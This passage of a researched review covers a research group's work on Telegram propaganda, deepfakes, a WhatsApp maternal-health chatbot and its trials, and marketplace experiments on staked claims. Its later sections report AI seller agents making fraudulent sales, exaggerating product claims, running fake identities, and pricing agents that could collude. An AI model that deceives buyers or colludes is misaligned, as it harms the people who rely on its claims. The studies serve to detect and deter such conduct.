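The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts to the bans. It deletes 12 channels from a record of past forwards and leaves everything else unchanged. But the owner of a banned channel can open another, subscribers can move to the new one, and other channels can forward straight from the seeds. Such reactions are worth taking seriously because Twitter's blocks may have pushed Trump's messages onto other sites, according to Sanderson and colleagues' study of his tweets.

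Researchers could run a better test using methods from Mehta's doctorate. When Telegram restricts a channel, they could compare the change in how widely its usual stories spread with the change for similar stories from channels that Telegram left alone. Until someone does this, the list of 12 channels is more useful for monitoring than for deciding which channels to ban. Shah and colleagues find that the 12 channels post more during major events, such as the Wagner group's mutiny in June 2023, and that channels that had promoted false stories about Ukraine later did the same about the Crocus Hall attack in Moscow. Neither pattern is enough to show coordination, because ordinary news channels also post more on such days and move from one story to the next.

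### Deepfakes in elections

SimPPL's other 2024 study on disinformation, *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024), is a review for lawmakers and civil society groups. It describes how people make deepfakes, how software tries to detect them, and what rules the main platforms had by late 2023. The researchers found that detectors struggled with low-quality video and with compressed or rotated clips, and were often too slow for practical use.

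The review ends with four proposals: watermarks or certificates to authenticate genuine media, laws requiring labels on AI-altered content, media literacy programs for voters, and legal penalties for maliciously making or spreading deepfakes. A labeling law works best against people a regulator can identify and would do much less about an anonymous account abroad. It would cover one of the review's examples, Argentina's 2023 election, in which both leading candidates spread fakes of each other.

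The review by Ranka and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. It compares tools for making deepfakes by realism and ease of use but gives no error rates, and newer image and video models have long surpassed those tools.

### Sakhi

Sakhi is a health information service on WhatsApp that Mehta co-founded with Smriti Bhaya, then a city planning student at MIT, and others. It began in September 2023 as a chatbot about menstruation for women and girls in Bangladesh. Its early product page lists the charity WaterAid as a collaborator. The service later shifted its focus to pregnancy, and SimPPL now describes it as a platform for antenatal care in Marathi, Hindi and Bangla.

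*Sakhi Chatbot*, the team's application to MIT Solve, an MIT program for social ventures, describes the original design. A user types or speaks a question. The software searches material that the team has selected from health agencies and other trusted sources, then passes the relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write a reply. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent information, but the search can still return the wrong passage, or the model can misinterpret a relevant one.

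Mehta calls the system "human-in-the-loop", and experts help choose its source material. In India, Sakhi also works with ASHA workers, the community health workers who visit families at home, and gives them a digital tool for monitoring pregnancies and identifying high-risk cases. SimPPL also lists a framework for clinicians to review AI medical advice.

Neither explains when a reviewer sees an answer. A clinician who approves each reply before it goes out can stop a dangerous one, but a woman who asks about bleeding at midnight may have to wait until morning. Checking a sample afterwards can improve later answers but can't help a woman who has already acted on a bad one. A third option is to send only the risky questions to a person, which is safe only if the software reliably recognizes them.

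### The field trials

By about mid-2024, according to MIT Solve, Sakhi had launched pilots with over 200 users at six health centers around Dhaka and with over 100 girls from the Marma community in southeastern Bangladesh. The team hoped to raise awareness of menstrual hygiene by at least 15% in rural areas and 25% in cities within a year. An undated slide deck, SimPPL and AI4Good's *Sakhi*, mentions an ongoing study of girls and women aged 10 to 20, with approval from an ethics board.

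Global Changemakers, a charity that supports young activists, gives the clearest description of the work in India on its project page *Sakhi* (2025). The page sets out a plan for 150 pregnant women and eight ASHA workers in Jalgaon, a district of Maharashtra, with a local nonprofit, Aadhar Bahuddeshiya Sanstha. The women would get reminders about checkups, answers to health questions, and help claiming government benefits worth ₹10,800 each. Surveys before and after would measure changes in their knowledge and use of care.

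A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence here, because pregnancy itself changes both. A woman in her eighth month has usually been to more checkups than she had in her fourth, whether or not she uses the service. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the service at random and comparing the women who get it with those who don't. SimPPL says it is evaluating Sakhi in two such trials, one in India and one in Bangladesh, and dates the Jalgaon endline (the final round of data collection) to 2025. Global Changemakers mentions no control group, so the 150 women may be only the group that received the service, or the plan may have changed.

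Mehta gives a combined figure of more than 400 families in the two countries. Neither he nor SimPPL gives a sample size for each trial, a registration number or any endline results, and the outcomes appear to be unpublished. Registration would be especially useful here because the project could measure many outcomes, including knowledge, checkups and benefit claims. With enough outcomes, one or two will probably improve by chance, and a registered plan shows which one the researchers chose in advance.

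The trials may also be able to detect less than the number of families suggests. If researchers randomize by health worker, all the women one worker visits get the same treatment. Those women share a village and a clinic, so their results will tend to be alike. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of women per worker and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are. With 150 women, eight workers and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.05, the sample provides about as much information as 79 independent women. SimPPL hasn't said whether it randomized workers or individual women.

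### Testing language models on health questions

SimPPL has also worked with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on a benchmark that tests how well language models answer questions about reproductive health in several languages. SimPPL dates the project to 2025, and Mehta says the collaboration is continuing in 2026. Neither reports any benchmark scores.

*feat(blueprints)*, a proposal posted on GitHub by the user Varunrnair (2026), probably describes part of this work or something closely related, though it names neither SimPPL nor Cohere. It proposes a maternal health benchmark called "Sakhi", with 231 questions gathered from communities, each in English, Hindi and Marathi, for a total of 693 test cases. ASHA workers and staff at health nonprofits reviewed the reference answers. Asking the same questions in each language is a sensible choice, because if a model does well in English and badly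 in Marathi, harder questions can't be the reason.

The reference answers are more debatable. Varunrnair wants to test whether models give practical advice that suits the places where women will use it, and a textbook answer may not suit them. But if a common piece of local advice is wrong, a model could lose points for correcting it. The proposal mentions a separate set of tests based on expert answers, and such errors might show up where the two sets disagree. The benchmark also leaves out Bangla, the language Sakhi started in.

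The proposal had made little progress by June 11, 2026. Its automated check had failed because the file was too large, and a reviewer had suggested splitting it by language.

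## Multi-agent security and deception by AI sellers

In December 2023 Mehta and five other researchers held a workshop called "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety" at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It covered what can go wrong when AI agents deal with each other. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as writing advertisements for a seller. NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security* lists the other organizers as Christian Schroeder de Witt, Hawra Milani, Klaudia Krawiecka, Carla Cremer and Martin Strohmeier.

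Mehta posted the call for papers, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* (2023), but the whole committee signed it, so it is best read as the organizers' joint view. They argued that specialists in cybersecurity, AI capabilities, AI safety and policy had few places to share what they knew, although systems of many agents raise problems for all of them. For instance, two AI agents that set prices for rival shops could settle into keeping prices high. A cybersecurity team could confirm that nobody had broken into either agent, and a safety team could confirm that each followed its owner's instructions, but neither check would reveal the problem. A regulator worried about it may not know how to test for it. The organizers' listed topics included collusion in marketplaces, AI deception of people and the use of agent-based models to study security.

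They defined the field very broadly. Security included freedom from coercion as well as corporate and national security, and their examples of multi-agent systems ranged from self-driving vehicles to digital assistants. This breadth probably helped a first workshop attract papers, but it gives researchers little idea of which problem to work on first. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, later defined the field more narrowly, around threats that arise or grow because agents interact with each other, with people and with institutions. He credits the 2023 workshop, which he helped organize, with introducing multi-agent security, but he still described the research as scattered across disciplines.

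### Simulated people

The workshop program included a position paper by Mehta and seven SimPPL colleagues (Surve, Rathod et al., 2023). *Multiagent Simulators for Social Networks* argues for simulators like the one Mehta had built during his doctorate. He had studied ranking algorithms and coordinated campaigns with his, and researchers could also use such simulators to compare policies before a platform tries any of them on real users. Facebook was already doing something similar, with bots trained on anonymized activity logs that simulated user behavior in a parallel version of the site.

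Surve and colleagues claim only that a simulator can show the relative effects of policies. Relative effects are easier to predict than absolute ones, because an error that affects every policy equally won't change their order. But some errors favor one policy over another. For example, if simulated users can never leave the site, strict rules will look better than they are.

The paper also raises several objections to its own proposal. The results depend on parameters that are hard to estimate for a large platform, and fitting them to existing data may bias the model toward reproducing existing conditions. The platforms have restricted the data that researchers would need, and they keep changing their algorithms. A model can also match the totals while getting individuals' behavior wrong. For example, 1,000 shares of a false story could come from 1,000 people sharing it once each or from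 ten people sharing it 100 times each. A simulator that produced either pattern would match the total, but a cap of five shares per person would have no effect in the first case and would cut the total to 50 in the second.

Surve and colleagues hoped that language models would make simulated users more realistic. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real tweets to 13,835 language-model agents and tested ways to increase engagement with news. Adding two news posts to a 40-post feed raised engagement from 0.03 to 0.23 actions per step, and placing them at or near the top raised it to 1.62.

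When the researchers added news, the effects were in the same direction as in a human experiment, and similar in size after adjusting for how much news each study added. The match is loose because the human experiment measured news watching rather than likes and reposts. The researchers had no human comparison for moving posts to the top, where the agents seem least likely to resemble people. A person may stop scrolling after ten posts, but each agent received all 40 at once, so its preference for the first few may be a quirk of how language models process text.

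Li and colleagues also review earlier tests. In one, agents given demographic profiles reproduced 76% of experimental findings in marketing research. Other tests showed that agents vary less than people do and that their answers can change when a test is repeated. Li and colleagues conclude that such simulations can help researchers choose what to try on people, but can't replace human trials.

### How a staked claim works

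In his postdoctoral work at Boston University and MIT, Mehta used real people as the buyers in a simulated market. The experiments test an idea developed by Marshall Van Alstyne, a Boston University professor who compares misinformation to pollution because much of the harm falls on people other than the one who produces it. He proposes letting anyone who makes a claim back it with a deposit, which they would lose if the claim were found false. He and his colleagues call this a "truth warrant", also known as a staked claim.

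An illustration with invented numbers shows how the deposit works. Suppose a seller earns 4 more by lying about a product than by being honest, and has staked 10 on the claim. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected loss is 5, so lying doesn't pay. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is only 3, so it does. More generally, with a gain $g$ from lying, a stake $w$ and a probability $p$ of being caught, lying pays when

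$$g > pw.$$

Here the break-even probability is $4/10$, or 40%. Doubling the stake would halve it.

This calculation applies only to a seller who has staked something. Staking is voluntary, so a dishonest seller can decline and risk only a bad rating. The design therefore works only if buyers avoid claims with no stake behind them, and an experiment can test whether they do.

### The marketplace experiment

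The main publication is *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), from the information systems conference ICIS. According to its abstract, an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales demonstrated deception by AI agents and showed that staked claims limit it. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but they appear in *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, an April 2025 working paper by the same team (Mehta, Aaron Nichols, Nina Mazar and Van Alstyne) that reports an experiment with 250 people and 5,208 rounds.

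It is unclear whether these are the same experiment, because accounts of the sellers differ. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Mehta co-wrote, describes the conference experiment as one in which language models sold to people. In the working paper, the sellers are seven bots following programmed strategies. The team may have run the experiment again with new sellers, since Boston University's *Advancing decentralized governance to reduce misinformation and digital harm* mentions more than five generative AI models and over 2,500 participants across the project. But the matching numbers would also fit a single experiment described in two ways. This matters because cheating by a bot programmed to cheat is not evidence that an AI system would choose to do so. The results below come from the working paper and are mainly evidence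 about how people buy.

The researchers randomly assigned 125 people to each of two markets. In each of seven rounds, a buyer could choose up to three of seven products, all advertised as high quality. Buyers in both markets saw the price, the seller's name and the seller's ratings. In one market, sellers could also stake 8 on their claim, and buyers could see who had done so and who had lost earlier challenges. A seller with bad ratings could change its brand name for free and start again. The payoffs were as follows:

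| Product | Value to buyer | Price | Production cost | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, no stake | 14 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| High quality, staked | 14 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Low quality sold as high, no stake | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Low quality sold as high, staked and challenged | 6 | 12 | 2 | 2, after losing the stake |

A buyer who chooses an unstaked product gains 4 if it is as advertised and loses 4 if it is not. A staked product is worth 2 either way, ignoring the small fee for a challenge, because a cheated buyer receives the deposit. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome should therefore choose the unstaked product only if it is more than 75% likely to be as advertised.

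People bought about 0.31 more units per round of a staked product than of an unstaked one, and about 0.16 more for each additional point of net rating (thumbs up minus thumbs down). The team concludes that staking is nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares having any stake with gaining a single rating point. On the same figures, a two-point lead in net rating is worth slightly more than a stake.

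Staked products also made their first sale 3.3 rounds earlier than unstaked ones, which is nearly half the game. Much of that gap comes from unstaked products selling later than products in the ratings-only market. The team's regression implies an average first sale at about round 3.2 for staked products and 6.6 for unstaked products in the same market, compared with 5.1 in the ratings-only market. These figures assume that the regression's "condition" variable marks the market with stakes, which fits the reported sales totals. So buyers do become suspicious of sellers who don't stake, as the design requires, but this suspicion would also hurt an honest seller who can't afford a stake.

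Buyers gained less on average in the market with stakes, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The researchers attribute this mainly to staked products costing 20% more while buyers' budgets stayed the same. Some buyers also lost money by challenging true claims.

The evidence that stakes reduce lying is weaker than the evidence on sales. The working paper reports fewer false claims in the market with stakes, but according to a note left in the draft, this result still needs a statistical test. The experiment may also not have tested the penalty for staking money on a lie. Its bots were the same seven types of seller as in an earlier pilot with 50 people. Mehta's slides on that pilot, *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, list the rules for each type, and all seven stake only when their product is high quality. If the later experiment kept those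 rules, no seller ever staked money on a lie, so the label was completely reliable.

Mehta saw part of this problem. In the slides, he asks whether the pilot's pattern is "kind of by design" and proposes a stricter test in which staked products cost more. The later experiment raised the premium on staked products from 10% to 20%, and people still bought them.

### Markets with AI on both sides

Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for both buyers and sellers, with ten of each in every ten-round run. They told the sellers to maximize profit and allowed them to advertise any quality, regardless of the product's actual quality. A successful lie earned $6, an honest high-quality sale earned $4, and the stake was $8. A staked lie was therefore less profitable on average than an honest high-quality sale once the chance of a successful challenge passed $(6-4)/8$, or 25%.

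Over five runs of each market, fraudulent sales fell from an average of 46 per run with ratings alone to 14 with stakes. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the fraudulent share fell from about 13% to 3%. Buyers' total gain nearly doubled.

These results are harder to interpret than they look because the buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, so neither ratings nor stakes could affect a seller's sales. Lei and colleagues show that the most profitable strategy in both markets was therefore to lie every time and never stake anything. GPT-4o didn't do this, and most of its sales were honest even without stakes. The drop in fraud seems to reflect how the model responded to the rules in its instructions, and a more capable model might find the most profitable strategy.

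The team also sent sellers messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With stakes available, fraud almost disappeared in the first two cases. In the price war case, fraudulent sales averaged 8.0 per run, compared with 9.8 with ratings alone. Lei and colleagues suggest that stakes work less well when margins shrink, but each average comes from only five runs, which varied widely. The platform also fixed all prices, so the messages described a price war that did not take place.

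*Toolflation* (October 2026) provides better evidence that AI sellers will exaggerate without being encouraged to. In the study, agents told only to compete rewrote the descriptions of real software tools from an online store. With every model tested, their claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, the claims became so exaggerated that buyers ended up choosing tools by their position in the list.

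### Who judges, and who can afford to stake

In the April 2025 experiment, a program that knew each product's true quality settled every challenge. The team's full design instead uses a jury of other users, as the Chinese delivery company Meituan does for customer complaints, and a jury will make mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a liar loses the stake and $f$ the probability that an honest seller does. The average penalty for lying rather than being honest is $(p-f)w$. In the illustration above, if a jury catches 50% of lies but also punishes 20% of honest sellers, the penalty is 3, which is less than the 4 gained by lying, so lying is profitable again. Honest sellers also lose 2 on average each time, and many would probably stop staking.

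A fee for challenges can discourage frivolous ones. Harper and Bambauer (2026) discuss this problem in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, an article on the American Enterprise Institute's website. They draw on a similar proposal by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert, who suggest a fee of a few percent of the deposit. The fee must be large enough to deter weak challenges without blocking good ones. Some buyers in the experiment challenged true claims, which suggests that setting the fee will be difficult in practice.

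Harper and Bambauer find the approach promising but point out that a false claim may be more believable with a stake behind it, at least until someone challenges it. Nichols's dissertation, *Truth warrants* (2025), supports this concern. It tested staking on news shared on social media and found that stakes improved the quality of the news people shared but also made news seem more accurate. That effect is useful when the news is true, but a mistaken or slow jury does more harm when the news is false.

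Many real claims are also vaguer than those in the game, where quality is a value stored in a computer. A jury can't settle whether a chair is "the most comfortable you'll ever own". Software tools are a more promising place to start, because a marketplace can run a tool and compare the result with its description. *Toolflation* recommends such checks for marketplaces used by AI agents.

Small sellers may also struggle to afford the stakes. In Lei and colleagues' market, each seller has $18 a round, and a high-quality product costs $4 to make and $8 to stake. If both amounts come out of the same budget, the seller can afford only one staked high-quality product. (Lei and colleagues describe the budget as enough for two, which would take $24.) If the seller spends the remaining $6 on three honestly labeled low-quality products, it earns $7 in total. It would earn $9 by making nine low-quality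 products and labeling them honestly, so a seller short of cash would do better to make only low-quality products. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit to sellers disappears if stakes come out of the production budget. A platform could lend sellers the stake or insure them against losing it, although insurance would also weaken the deterrent.

In his slides, Mehta raises the opposite case, of a liar rich enough not to care about losing deposits. He replies that such a person currently faces no penalty, and that the stake should grow with the claim's reach. That is a fair answer, but a growing stake would be harder for an honest small business to afford if its advertisement became popular.

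### Fake identities and real marketplaces

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) study fraud from the buyer's side. In their simulated used-car market, a single dishonest agent controls several of the twelve sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones. When one identity's reputation falls too low, the agent replaces it with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8 out of 1. Fraud took under 5% of revenue with three fake sellers and 10–17% with nine. With nine, buyers also became so cautious that bidding fell by about 40%.

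The researchers first told buyers to compare each car's price and description with its seller's reputation. With six fake sellers, this cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%. They then trained a small model to detect fakes, raising its detection rate from 88% to 92%. That model bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time, so honest sellers lost some sales because of its caution.

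Like the bots in Mehta's experiment, the fraudster in *Agent Bazaar* is dishonest by design, so neither study tests whether an AI seller would choose to cheat. But they do suggest that stakes and better detection by buyers could work together as defenses. A stake is attached to a claim rather than a name, so a fraudster with nine identities needs nine deposits and gains nothing by abandoning a name after losing its deposit. Better detection allows smaller stakes. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of catching a lie from 50% to 80% lowers the necessary stake from just over 8 to just over 5, which more small sellers could afford. Karten and colleagues did not test stakes.

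It is uncertain whether these results predict behavior in a real marketplace. Buyers in Mehta's experiment received new money every round, and the game ended after seven rounds. More seriously, its ratings-only market is meant to represent sites such as eBay and Amazon, which already refund many buyers when an item doesn't match the seller's description. Lei and colleagues cite a 2016 study of eBay in which adding buyer protection worked better than reputation alone. If refunds already provide most of the benefit, adding stakes would help less than it did in the experiment. Stakes could still help where a refund isn't enough, for example when a false claim about a part leads a buyer to ruin a machine. A field trial should therefore compare staked claims with a marketplace's existing refund policy.
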